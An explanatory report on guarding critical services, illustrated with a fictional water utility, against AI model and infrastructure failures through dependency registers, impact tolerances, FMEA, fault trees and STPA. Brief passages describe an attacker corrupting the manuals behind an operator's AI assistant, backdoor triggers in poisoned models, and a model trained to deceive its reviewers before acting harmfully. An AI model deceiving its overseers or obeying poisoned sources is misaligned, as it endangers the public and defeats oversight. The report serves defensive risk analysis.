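# Preventing AI model and infrastructure failures from disabling critical systems

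## What can fail and what counts as a worst case

A critical system is one whose failure would endanger life or interrupt an essential service such as power, water, payments or air traffic control. Operators increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict faults, advise staff and, in some places, adjust equipment directly. Protecting a critical system against AI failure means finding the worst ways the AI, or the computing infrastructure it runs on, can fail, and designing the service to survive them. Engineers in chemical plants, aviation and nuclear power developed much of this method long before operators used AI to control equipment.

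New software is hard to add to critical systems. *SoK*, a research survey from the Australian science agency CSIRO (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), lists some of the reasons: the service has to run continuously, old equipment sits beside new, operators get few chances to test, and some actions must happen within a fixed time.

AI and critical infrastructure also depend on each other. *Load-Bearing*, a paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that AI is becoming essential to energy grids, transport and communications, while AI itself needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable the tools a grid operator was relying on to restore power. They write that a model failure at a bank may cause a needless fraud alert, whereas the failure of an AI-enabled control system at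 a utility may cut off power and water. They also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in. The paper makes a policy argument about the United States and does not report how often such failures happen.

### The example: a water utility

The worked examples from here on use a fictional water utility that runs twelve treatment works. Each takes in river water, filters it, adds chlorine to kill germs and pumps it into tanks that feed homes and hospitals. The right dose changes with the river because organic matter reacts with chlorine and uses it up, so a flood that washes soil into the water raises the amount needed. The chlorine left after those reactions, called the residual, is what protects customers.

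An on-site computer at each works runs a learned model, a program that gets its behaviour from past data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Every five minutes, the model uses readings of flow, temperature, cloudiness and residual chlorine to set the dosing pump. It makes 288 settings a day at each works and 3,456 across the utility, far more than staff could check one by one. The model is part of the utility's operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment.

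The second AI system is a language model that the utility rents from a cloud provider, and it is not connected to any pump. It summarizes the alarms from all twelve works for the control room and uses the maintenance manuals to draft work orders for repair crews.

The service to protect is a continuous supply of safe drinking water. The two worst outcomes are that under-treated or over-dosed water reaches customers and that the supply stops. Preventing the first can cause the second. If staff shut a treatment works whenever they doubt the dose, they keep bad water out of the mains but drain the tanks, and once pressure in the pipes falls far enough, dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks. Engineers call a condition a safe state if they can put a system into it and keep it there without causing harm, and a closed works meets that definition only for as long as the tanks last.

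### From a fault to public harm

A wrong number from a model causes harm only if it passes through several layers and affects the water. Suppose the dosing model computes half the dose that the river water needs that morning. The serving infrastructure (the computers, network and power supply that run the model) delivers this figure on time. The surrounding software finds it within the permitted range and passes it to the pump. The operator on shift gets no alarm, the pump delivers the low dose, and under-treated water flows to the tanks. Any of these layers could have stopped this fault or introduced one of its own.

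The language model can lead to the same harm by misleading staff. If its summary leaves out a low-chlorine alarm at one works, the shift engineer may send the only available crew to a different works. Keeping an AI system away from the controls therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Thapa and colleagues describe a similar path in an electricity grid, where an operator uses an AI assistant that draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The operator, who is tired, short of time and facing too many alerts, accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The action breaks no single component, but it may alter protection settings in a way that puts more stress on neighbouring systems, while other tools keep reusing the same wrong information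 and delay the recovery. The researchers constructed this scenario, so it shows that such a path is coherent but not how often it would occur.

### Model failures and infrastructure failures

A failure mode is a specific way a component can fail, such as giving no output, a late output or a plausible but wrong output. For AI in a critical service, the most useful distinction is between model failures and failures of the infrastructure that runs the model, because the two look very different to control room operators.

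| What happens at the utility | Kind of failure | What the control room sees |
|---|---|---|
| Rain muddies the river beyond anything in the training data, and the model sets half the right dose | Model: wrong output | Settings arrive on time |
| The river's chemistry shifts over two years, and the dose falls a little further short each month | Model: silent degradation | No change from one day to the next |
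| An attacker alters the manuals behind the language model | Model: manipulation | Summaries read normally |
| The cloud provider's service goes down | Infrastructure: outage | Summaries stop |
| A supplier's faulty update crashes the dosing computers | Infrastructure: bad update | New settings stop, perhaps at several works at once |
| Storm damage cuts the electricity to a works | Infrastructure: loss of power or of a site | All signals from the works stop |

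Most infrastructure failures are obvious when they happen, but most model failures are not, and an attacker can exploit this. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) note in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that someone who poisons training data or plants a hidden trigger can leave a model that seems to work normally until the trigger appears. The two kinds of failure can also overlap. An update that loads the wrong version of the dosing model is an infrastructure fault, but it produces a stream of wrong doses, as a model failure would.

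In silent degradation, a model keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse, so a service can be available but wrong. Suppose staff want 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre in the water leaving a treatment works, and the chlorine sensor drifts until it reads 0.3 too high. The reading rises to 0.8, and the model cuts the dose until the reading returns to 0.5. The water now contains only 0.2. A check on whether the system is running will pass, because every setting arrived on schedule and within the permitted range. The control room screen also shows the target of 0.5. Only a measurement independent of that sensor, such as a laboratory sample, will expose the error.

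The harm a failure causes depends on the conditions when it happens. The worst case is the most harmful outcome that a failure could credibly lead to, taking account of what else may be failing at the time. If the cloud-based language model that summarises alarms goes down on a quiet afternoon, staff read the raw alarms and lose some time. If it goes down in a storm, with the river rising, one works already closed and several hundred alarms on the screen, they may miss the one about chlorine, which could lead to unsafe water. An analyst who rates each failure on its own will overlook this more serious outcome.

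### How small faults become large accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on such combinations after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, Perrow (1999) traces certain accidents to two properties of the system itself. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot work out at the time. Tight coupling means that processes run fast, staff cannot isolate the failed part, and there is no other way to keep the system running. Perrow argues that a system with both properties will eventually have such an accident. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

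In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins quotes at length Perrow's case of an airliner over Iowa. The trouble began at the coffee maker, which no designer had thought of as part of the flight controls. A bundle of wires had chafed where it ran behind the machine. A short circuit there sent far more current through the wires than they normally carried, burning the insulation off neighbouring wires. A circuit breaker that should have cut the power did not operate, although it worked in later tests. Warning lights did not come on. The crew could not dump fuel, so they landed 21,000 pounds overweight, at night, without flaps or reverse thrust, and ran off the end of the runway.

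If the water utility's dosing model and low-chlorine alarm both rely on one sensor, a drifting sensor can cause the wrong dose and also keep the alarm from sounding. The utility is only partly tightly coupled. Its tanks give operators hours to respond, but they can't recall badly dosed water once it reaches the taps. Sharma and Pursiainen apply Perrow's theory to AI in infrastructure more widely and argue that a small disturbance can spread from one sector to the next, often through electricity and communications.

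Perrow argued that extra safeguards add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident, and that some systems should not be built at all. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept the point about safeguards and repeat an example. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they call Perrow's conclusion too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning more than one component that can do the same job. Designers can also remove a hazard altogether, simplify the system, or loosen the coupling between its parts. Air traffic control loosens coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping ample space between aircraft, so that a controller has time to correct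 a mistake. This position is more useful to operators than Perrow's, because they can seldom shut down a system such as the water supply permanently.

### Accidents without a broken part

Perrow focused on accidents that begin with a failure. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for more than twenty years that accidents can happen without any component failing. In her 2004 paper, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she cites the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander. In both cases, the components worked as their designers had planned, but their behaviour harmed the system as a whole.

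She therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a stored picture of the process and corrects this picture with feedback. Accidents follow when the picture and the process part company, because the feedback is wrong, late or missing, or because the picture was wrong from the start. The drifting sensor fits this description exactly: the pump, the computer and the model all did their jobs, and the picture was false. In Leveson's terms the utility has a constraint to enforce, that residual chlorine stays within a safe range, and its engineers should ask what could let the residual leave that range without anyone correcting it. A list of breakable parts answers a narrower question. (Methods of hazard analysis turn the broader one into a procedure.)

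Leveson's fullest illustration is in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, which reworks the official findings on a 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short stop to replace its catalyst pellets. They warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the pellets and gave off gas. The liquid level in a connected vessel rose too high, and an automatic device closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The operators had no training in start-ups, expected the pressure to fluctuate and thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief valves and the reactor exploded, although every protective device had worked as designed until then.

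Everyone at the plant believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. No learned model was involved at Moerdijk, and Leveson, who worked from the published report, admits to guessing at some of management's reasons. But a user of AI could easily make the same mistake. For example, the utility could keep relying on a two-year-old trial after a supplier retrains the dosing model or the river changes.

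### Preventing failure and surviving it

Better control still depends on someone having thought of the danger. Resilience engineering, which dates from a 2006 book by the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, studies how organisations and systems keep working, adapt and recover when something unforeseen happens. The Australian radiation safety regulator, ARPANSA, uses a definition of resilience by Hollnagel and colleagues that covers adjustment before, during and after a disturbance, in both expected and unexpected conditions. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) argues that resilience is a set of things a system can do, such as noticing early signs of trouble and starting to adapt, rather than a state it has.

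A good record is therefore weak evidence of resilience. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods says that reliability describes the past and is a guide to the future only if the future resembles the past. The utility could learn little from ten years without a bad dose about how it would handle a flood worse than any in those years. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) also distinguishes the capacity to keep functioning under challenge from bouncing back afterwards and from being robust enough to absorb a wider range of shocks, both of which are often called resilience too. These can conflict. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* observes that a composite power pole is more robust than a wooden one but costs more and makes recovery harder.

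Hollnagel later called his approach "Safety-II" and contrasted it with "Safety-I", his name for what he took to be current engineering practice. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replies that his description of Safety-I has little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done in at least seventy years. Both sides accept that people can prepare for a failure without predicting everything that might cause it, and this matters more to an operator than the dispute over history. Dulac and colleagues, including Leveson, note that a shipbuilder need not predict every cause of sinking to provide lifeboats.

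Preventing a failure and surviving one are separate tasks that require separate spending. The utility prevents failures by training the dosing model on flood data, testing each update before use and maintaining its sensors. It survives them if the tanks are full and it has a fallback, which is another way of delivering the service, often reduced or manual. Here the fallback could be a printed dosing table and staff who have practised with it. Prevention can make failures harder to survive, because the better the model performs, the less often anyone doses by hand and the harder it becomes to justify keeping people who can. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) applies Perrow's theory to AI and argues that firms and nations well prepared for recurring accidents could outperform less prepared ones, including the winners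 of the initial race to develop AI.

An organisation should decide before an accident the most disruption to a service that it can accept. This limit is called an impact tolerance. The utility might decide that no water outside the safe chlorine range may enter the mains, and that no district may go without water for more than eight hours. The first rule determines when staff must close a works, and the second limits how long they can leave it closed.

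## Listing what a critical service depends on

A utility can prepare for losing a component only if it knows its service needs that component. Dependency mapping means tracing everything a service relies on and recording it in a register. The law already requires financial firms in Britain and the European Union to do this, but *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that many leave AI out. In Shelby's account, one group of staff checks whether a model is accurate and fair, another keeps services running, and the two rarely share a register. An AI system can therefore pass every quality check while a vital service depends on it completely and has no substitute. Shelby infers this from how firms are organised and doesn't count how many leave AI out.

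### Tracing a service back to its suppliers

The mapping starts from the service because a list of models can include only the AI that someone already knows about. At the water utility, staff would begin with safe water at a customer's tap and work back through the tanks, pumps, chlorine dosing and filters to the river. At each stage they would ask what controls the equipment, what data it uses and who would notice a wrong setting. This would turn up the dosing model, the rented language model that summarises alarms (the "alarm assistant" from here on) and any AI inside a product the utility bought for another purpose, such as a pump controller.

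Staff also need to identify whatever relies on the AI. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, advises operators to list this as well as what the AI relies on. If the utility's purchasing software orders chlorine according to the doses the model sets, and those doses are too low, the software will order too little. Staff who discover the error may then lack the chlorine to correct it.

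They then trace each AI component down to its power supply. Part of the utility's register might look like this:

| What the component needs | Dosing model | Alarm assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | A supplier that retrains and updates the model | A cloud company that rents out the language model |
| Computing | One computer at each works | One cloud region, a group of data centres in the same area |
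| Network | Local cables, plus an internet link for updates | The control room's internet connection |
| Identity service, which checks logins | Needed by the supplier's engineers | Needed by control room staff |
| Data feed | Sensors for flow, temperature, cloudiness and chlorine | Alarms from twelve works, and the maintenance manuals |
| Power | The works' electricity supply | Electricity at the control room and the data centre |

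Reading across the rows can expose a shared weakness. If both components use the same identity service, its failure would lock control room staff out of the alarm assistant and stop the supplier's engineers from repairing a dosing computer remotely.

The list needs more than the supplier's name. CISA tells operators to ask where a vendor hosts its models and whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. Robert Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) suggests also asking what continuity commitments the vendor will give. He expects a market correction at some point and warns that an AI product could vanish overnight.

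### Setting a tolerance for wrong answers

Operators usually express an impact tolerance as a length of time, such as the utility's limit of eight hours without water. A time limit doesn't catch a model that keeps running while its output gets worse unnoticed. Shelby gives the example of a lender whose credit-scoring model gets worse as the firm takes on a new kind of customer. He proposes that firms also set a tolerance for correctness, deciding in advance how bad the output can get before they treat the model as failed.

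The utility has already decided that no water outside the safe chlorine range may enter the mains. Suppose the range starts at 0.3 milligrams per litre and the target is 0.5. Staff need to act before the level falls to 0.3, so they decide that any laboratory sample below 0.4 means the dosing model has failed and they must switch to the printed dosing table.

Whether this works depends on how often the utility takes samples. If the chlorine sensor's error grows by 0.01 a day, the model will keep cutting the dose to match, and the true level will fall to 0.4 on day 10 and 0.3 on day 20. Weekly samples would reveal the problem on day 14, when the level is 0.36, but monthly samples wouldn't reveal it until day 30, after ten days of unsafe water. Neither schedule would help in a flood, which can double the required dose within hours, so the utility also needs a continuous measurement that doesn't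 depend on the same sensor.

The tolerance for the alarm assistant should be that it never omits an alarm about chlorine or pressure, rather than an average. A summary that covers 99 of 100 alarms is 99% complete, but the missing one may be the low-chlorine alarm. The utility could test the assistant every morning on a fixed set of old alarms with a known correct summary. Shelby recommends such test sets, though he admits that monitoring is much harder when an outside company runs the model and can change the version without notice.

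### Deciding which dependencies matter most

Shelby sorts the register's entries with a criticality-substitutability matrix. Criticality is how badly losing an AI component would damage an important service, and he rates it high or low. Substitutability is how easily the organisation could carry on without the component, and it has three classes. A dependency is substitutable if the organisation could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort and delay. It is degradable if the service could revert to a reduced or non-AI method within its impact tolerance. It is irreducible if there is no workable alternative, so the service would fail without the AI. Combining the two ratings gives four tiers.

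| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | Shelby's recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Get assurances from the provider, plan an exit, inform the board and work to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse it |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain the component and watch for growing importance |
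| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

Shelby's example of a Tier 1 dependency is a bank that monitors payments for suspicious activity. The bank replaces its old rules engine, a program that applies fixed tests to each payment, with a machine-learning model. While the bank can still go back to the rules engine, the model belongs in Tier 2. If the bank retires the engine and has no other non-AI method, the model moves to Tier 1, even if its accuracy has not changed. A review of the model alone would miss this increase in risk because it came from retiring the engine. Shelby suggests keeping a maintained set of rules as a fallback. The bank would have to pay for the upkeep of a system it hopes never to use, which is presumably why firms retire such systems.

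The utility's dosing model has high criticality. It is degradable, and so in Tier 2, if staff can dose from the printed table and have practised doing so. The tier also depends on how many works are affected at once. Suppose the utility has enough trained staff to dose by hand at four of its twelve works. That is adequate if one dosing computer breaks, but if a faulty update stops all twelve, eight works have no fallback and their dependency on the model is irreducible in practice. An analyst who considers only a single breakdown will therefore put the model in the wrong tier.

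The alarm assistant starts in a much safer position. When the utility first installs it, operators still read every alarm themselves and use the summary as a second look. Its criticality is low and other companies rent out similar models, so it belongs in Tier 4. (If reading the raw alarms were the only alternative, the assistant would be degradable, and Shelby's table has no tier for a low-criticality dependency of that kind.)

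The assistant's importance can then grow without any change to the software. Operators find the summaries reliable and stop reading the full list. Managers cut the night shift from two people to one, and the shift engineer begins to send out repair crews based on the summary. The assistant now has high criticality. It stays in Tier 2 while the remaining operator can still cope with the raw alarms. In a storm that sets off several hundred alarms, one person probably can't, and the assistant belongs in Tier 1. Switching providers wouldn't help that night if it takes three weeks, which is a reason to write the expected switching time beside the word "substitutable". Shelby warns of this kind of scope creep and describes a similar risk at a firm that shrinks its call centre after introducing an AI assistant.

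Nobody has yet tested the framework empirically. Shelby calls his examples stylised and accepts that the two ratings are qualitative. He reports no trial in which different analysts rated the same dependency, and no evidence that firms using the matrix suffer fewer or shorter disruptions. He also designed it for finance in Britain and Europe, so using it at a water utility extends it beyond its intended sector. For now, its value is that it makes staff write down what they would do without each component.

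### Several uses of one provider

Rating each dependency separately can hide the importance of a company that supplies several of them. Shelby describes a financial firm that uses one AI provider for customer service, internal tools and new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical on its own, but the firm would lose them all at once if the provider failed. He therefore recommends assessing the provider as a whole.

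The utility can do this by sorting its register by supplier. It might find that the cloud company behind the alarm assistant also runs the identity service and the software its repair contractor uses to schedule crews. If that company had an outage, the control room would lose its summaries, staff could not log in to other systems, and the contractor would have to find its crews by telephone. Sorting the register won't show whether the telephone company relies on the same cloud. As Shelby notes, no single firm can fully see the dependencies it shares with the rest of its sector.

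Outage counts give some idea of how often a provider might fail the utility. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), the measurement company Ookla counted six major disruption days on leading AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Ookla used US reports from Downdetector, a website where people record problems with online services. It counted a day as a major disruption if reports about a service exceeded ten times their normal daily volume. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, Google's Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and OpenAI's ChatGPT for two. The total adds the platforms together, so a date on which two failed would count twice.

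The increase is large, but most of it comes from one platform, and a count of days leaves out how long each disruption lasted. User reports also depend on when people are working. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a major failure in July 2020 at GitHub, a service that stores software code. GitHub's engineers began investigating at 4:06 a.m. UTC, but users reported nothing until their working day began. Operators in a control room that runs all night would have noticed much sooner.

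Users sometimes report trouble that a provider has not announced. The technology site Notebookcheck describes a day when three large AI services posted outage notices but Google posted none for Gemini, although Downdetector received around 500 reports about it. Identifying the cause is harder for users than noticing the trouble, because a failed request looks the same to them whether the fault is in the model, the login system or the network.

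Providers' own availability figures are closer to what the utility needs. OpenAI reported 99.64% availability over 90 days for ChatGPT, or about eight hours of disruption, and 99.94% for its application programming interfaces (APIs), or a little over one hour. Other companies' software uses these APIs to reach OpenAI's models. Reports from people using a chat website may therefore exaggerate the risk to an alarm assistant that connects through an API. But APIs can also be unreliable. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts Claude's API at around 99.05% over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Forty half-hour failures would produce the same percentage as one 20-hour failure, but if the utility can tolerate only four hours at a time without the alarm assistant, the single long failure would be unacceptable.

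### How the register goes wrong

A service can start using AI without anyone at the organisation choosing it. CISA notes that certain OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. A vendor can also switch on a new AI feature through a software update. For example, an update to the utility's pump controllers might include a model that delays pumping until electricity is cheap. The tanks would then be lower every evening, and a reserve that used to last eight hours would last five. Staff would not add the model to the register, because the utility never bought an AI system.

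CISA recommends contracts that require the vendor to explain its AI features, provide a software bill of materials (a list of the components inside a product), and let the operator control when AI features are on or off. These terms are easiest to obtain before a purchase, so equipment already in service may need a separate check.

Other dependencies are hidden because they involve a supplier's supplier. On 12 June 2025, Cloudflare, which provides network, security and computing services, had an outage of 2 hours and 28 minutes. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) explains that many Cloudflare products relied on one storage service, Workers KV, and that part of Workers KV relied on an outside cloud provider. ThousandEyes, which analyses internet outages, identifies the provider as Google Cloud.

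When Google Cloud failed, every request to run a model on Cloudflare's AI service failed too, because the service used Workers KV to route requests. All identity-based logins through Cloudflare's access product failed for the same reason, as did an emergency override meant to let users disconnect from its WARP network software. A customer whose register listed only "Cloudflare" would have had no warning of this, and could have lost both its main service and its backup if it had chosen Google Cloud as the backup.

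Public incident reports seldom supply the missing information. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of AI outages and found that 95% of vendors' status reports gave no root cause. Among disruptions to developer services that did have a stated cause, the most common cause was a problem at an upstream cloud provider, at 27%. That figure comes from the few reports that gave a cause, so it may not be typical, but it is consistent with *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. When ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had trouble at nearly the same time in September 2026, Politis' *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Hit by Widespread Disruptions* reported that no one had confirmed a common cause. The utility will usually have to ask its suppliers directly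 which companies they depend on.

Even a complete register soon goes out of date. Before the June outage, Cloudflare's engineers had removed one of the storage providers behind Workers KV while they rebuilt the system. A customer that had traced the earlier arrangement would have been relying on a backup that no longer existed.

An annual review would miss many such changes. The utility could instead give each entry a named owner and require that person to check it after a software update, a new contract or a cut in staffing. Staffing matters because a smaller night shift, rather than new software, made the alarm assistant critical. CISA also advises operators to log network traffic to AI services, and the utility can compare those logs with its register. A regular connection to a company that isn't in the register probably means someone added a dependency without recording it.

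## Finding the failure modes with the worst consequences

Once the water utility has a register of what its service depends on, it still needs to work out how each component can fail and which failures would put unsafe water in the mains. Three of the methods engineers use for this suit the dosing model. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) traces how the failure of each part could lead to harm. Fault tree analysis starts with a specific harm and works back to its possible causes. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identifies when commands from people or machines become dangerous.

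### Working up from the parts

In FMEA, a team lists every component, the ways it could fail at its job, and the effect of each failure on the whole system. The team then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. In the version that Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, used, each score runs from 1 to 5. Multiplying the three gives a risk priority number between 1 and 125, and a higher number means a more urgent problem. Three rows for one treatment works might look like this, with invented scores:

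| Component | How it fails | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine sensor | Drifts and reads too high | The model cuts the dose, and the water slowly becomes unsafe | 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 |
| Dosing computer | Freezes for ten minutes | The pump keeps its last setting, and the dose is slightly wrong | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Dosing model | Sets half the right dose in an extreme flood | Badly under-treated water reaches homes and hospitals | 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

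FMEA's strength is that the team has to consider every part, including the dull ones. For example, the team would have to consider the dosing pump's seal and would find that a leak could poison a worker. An analyst who started from the utility's two worst outcomes, unsafe water and no water, would have no reason to look at the seal.

The ranking is less reliable. In the table, a computer that freezes for ten minutes ranks as slightly more urgent than a flood that sends badly under-treated water to hospitals. This happens because the severity score stops at 5, however many people the failure would harm. A failure with the highest severity and the lowest likelihood can score at most 25, while a minor failure with severity 2 can reach 50 if it is frequent and hard to detect. The scores are also ranks rather than quantities, so a severity of 5 doesn't mean two and a half times as much harm as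 a severity of 2.

Sulaman and colleagues ran into this problem when they analysed a car's collision-avoidance system. They gave one of their 21 failure modes, an attacker posing as a measuring device, the highest severity and the lowest likelihood. Its risk priority number was 15, the lowest in their table and below that of a warning display that fails to light up. They call the number misleading in such cases. The utility can avoid this by reviewing every failure with a severity of 5 before it sorts the rest by score.

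Researchers have begun to adapt FMEA to AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version that links each failure mode to its causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would limit it. It covers faults in the model and its data, changes to a supplier's interface, unclear rules about whom to call, and staff who trust the machine too readily. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which training rewards a model for tricking its human reviewers, and the model later takes harmful actions. The example treats this failure as extremely critical despite its "low but non-zero" likelihood, a result that simply multiplying scores might not give.

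Another weakness of FMEA is that a team normally considers one failure at a time. The team would put the chlorine sensor and the low-chlorine alarm in separate rows, and might not consider what happens if both fail in the same week.

### Working down from the worst outcome

A fault tree shows how combinations of causes could lead to a failure. The analyst writes the worst outcome at the top and works down through its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. If the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the analyst can add small annual probabilities, although this slightly overstates the total because it double-counts years in which both causes occur.

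Here is a small tree for one works, again with invented numbers:

| Event | How it comes about | Probability in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads too high | Starting cause | 0.02 |
| Model sets too low a dose in a flood | Starting cause | 0.01 |
| Dose is too low | Sensor error OR model error | 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 |
| Low-chlorine alarm stays silent when needed | Starting cause | 0.05 |
| Under-treated water leaves the works unnoticed | Low dose AND silent alarm | 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015 |

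A probability of 0.0015 means about once in 670 years at one works, or once in 56 years across all twelve. (Getting realistic probabilities from tests is a separate job.)

That result depends on the alarm having its own sensor. If it shares the model's sensor, a sensor error alone is enough to let under-treated water leave the works, and the calculation becomes 0.02 + (0.01 × 0.05) = 0.0205. This would happen about once in 49 years, nearly 14 times as often. The tree makes this mistake easier to catch because the analyst has to ask whether the causes under an AND gate are independent.

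The utility needs a second tree for a district going without water for more than eight hours. Comparing the two trees can show where a safeguard against one failure could cause the other. For example, a device that closes the works whenever the chlorine reading is low would reduce the probability in the first tree, but it would add false low readings to the causes of lost supply in the second.

A fault tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of, which is one reason to use it together with FMEA. Nine of the 11 fault-tree studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* combined the two methods. Fault trees also suit events that either happen or don't, so they are awkward for a model that gets a little worse each month, or for two correct commands that arrive in the wrong order.

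### Asking when a command is unsafe

STPA applies Leveson's idea that safety is a problem of control. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. Analysts begin by identifying the losses they want to avoid, such as customers falling ill, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For the utility, one hazard is water in the mains with too little chlorine. Analysts reverse this hazard to get a constraint, which is that water in the mains must always have enough chlorine.

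Next, the analysts map who controls what and what information comes back. The dosing model controls the pump, and the chlorine sensor reports the result. The shift engineer can overrule the model, the supplier can change it, and managers decide how many people work each shift.

The analysts then take each command and ask how it could create a hazard. It could do so by being absent, by being given when it is harmful, by coming at the wrong time, or by lasting too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out what could cause each of these unsafe control actions. For the model's command to the dosing pump, they might write:

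| Problem | Unsafe control action | Conditions that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The model sends no new setting while a flood raises the dose needed | A faulty update has crashed the computer, and the pump keeps its last setting |
| Given | The model lowers the dose when the water already has too little chlorine | The chlorine sensor reads too high |
| Mistimed | The model raises the dose after the muddy water has passed the pump | The sensor for cloudiness is downstream of the pump and detects the mud too late |
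| Wrong duration | The model keeps the dose high for hours after the river clears | The software averages the readings over six hours, so it still includes the flood |

In the cases of the late dose and the prolonged dose, the sensor is accurate, the software averages correctly and the model responds as it was trained to, so a team looking for faulty parts could easily miss both. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues more generally that an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard.

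The same four questions apply to people. An engineer could cause harm by ordering a works to close when the tanks are nearly empty, or by switching to the printed dosing table an hour late. The map shows the alarm assistant as a source of information for the engineer, so an alarm missing from its summary could lead to either mistake.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley et al., 2026), for example, analyses a prototype robot with two arms that hold patients in position for a breast X-ray. It combines STPA with a method that checks whether each piece of information could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. Many of the hazards it identifies come from bad timing, premature actions and people or machines misreading the state of the system, rather than from broken components.

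Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI company that does internal research with a language model it doesn't fully trust. Some of the causes of failure he found were organisational. For example, staff might delay a shutdown to finish valuable work, and the security team might lack the authority to insist. He accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and he recommends a trial on a real system with the developer's help.

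He also cites a pilot at Google that is closer to the infrastructure side of the utility's problem. Two engineers worked part-time for five months, using STPA to study the reliability of a service, and identified defects. According to the published account, doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, but the effort was small enough for a utility to consider.

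Sulaman and colleagues note that STPA has no step equivalent to FMEA's scoring for ranking what it finds, so an analyst can end up with a long list and no indication of where to begin. A hospital study, *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, adds that the method is unfamiliar and can take a lot of time. The researchers prioritised scenarios partly by what interested the local department, and they warn that other hospitals can't simply adopt the results.

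### How the methods compare in practice

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on the collision-avoidance system. FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA identified 22, for a combined total of 30 different hazards. Eight came only from FMEA, and either nine or 11 came only from STPA (the paper's figure and table disagree). Some of the STPA-only hazards involved interactions between components, but none of the FMEA-only hazards did. Although the researchers concluded that the results were similar overall, using either method alone would have missed more than a quarter of the combined list.

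In this comparison, the effect of the method is hard to separate from that of the person using it, because a researcher with 20 years in industry did the FMEA and another, with at most five years' experience of the field, did the STPA.

Leveson reports a fairer comparison, published by other researchers in 2022. Before a fertiliser plant opened, an expert team examined one of its systems with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team considers departures from normal conditions, such as no flow in a pipe. After an accident at the plant, a second expert team applied STPA to the same system. This team knew nothing of the accident and used only information from before the plant opened. The HAZOP team had recommended 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team found the flaw with fewer than half as many people and in less than half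 the time.

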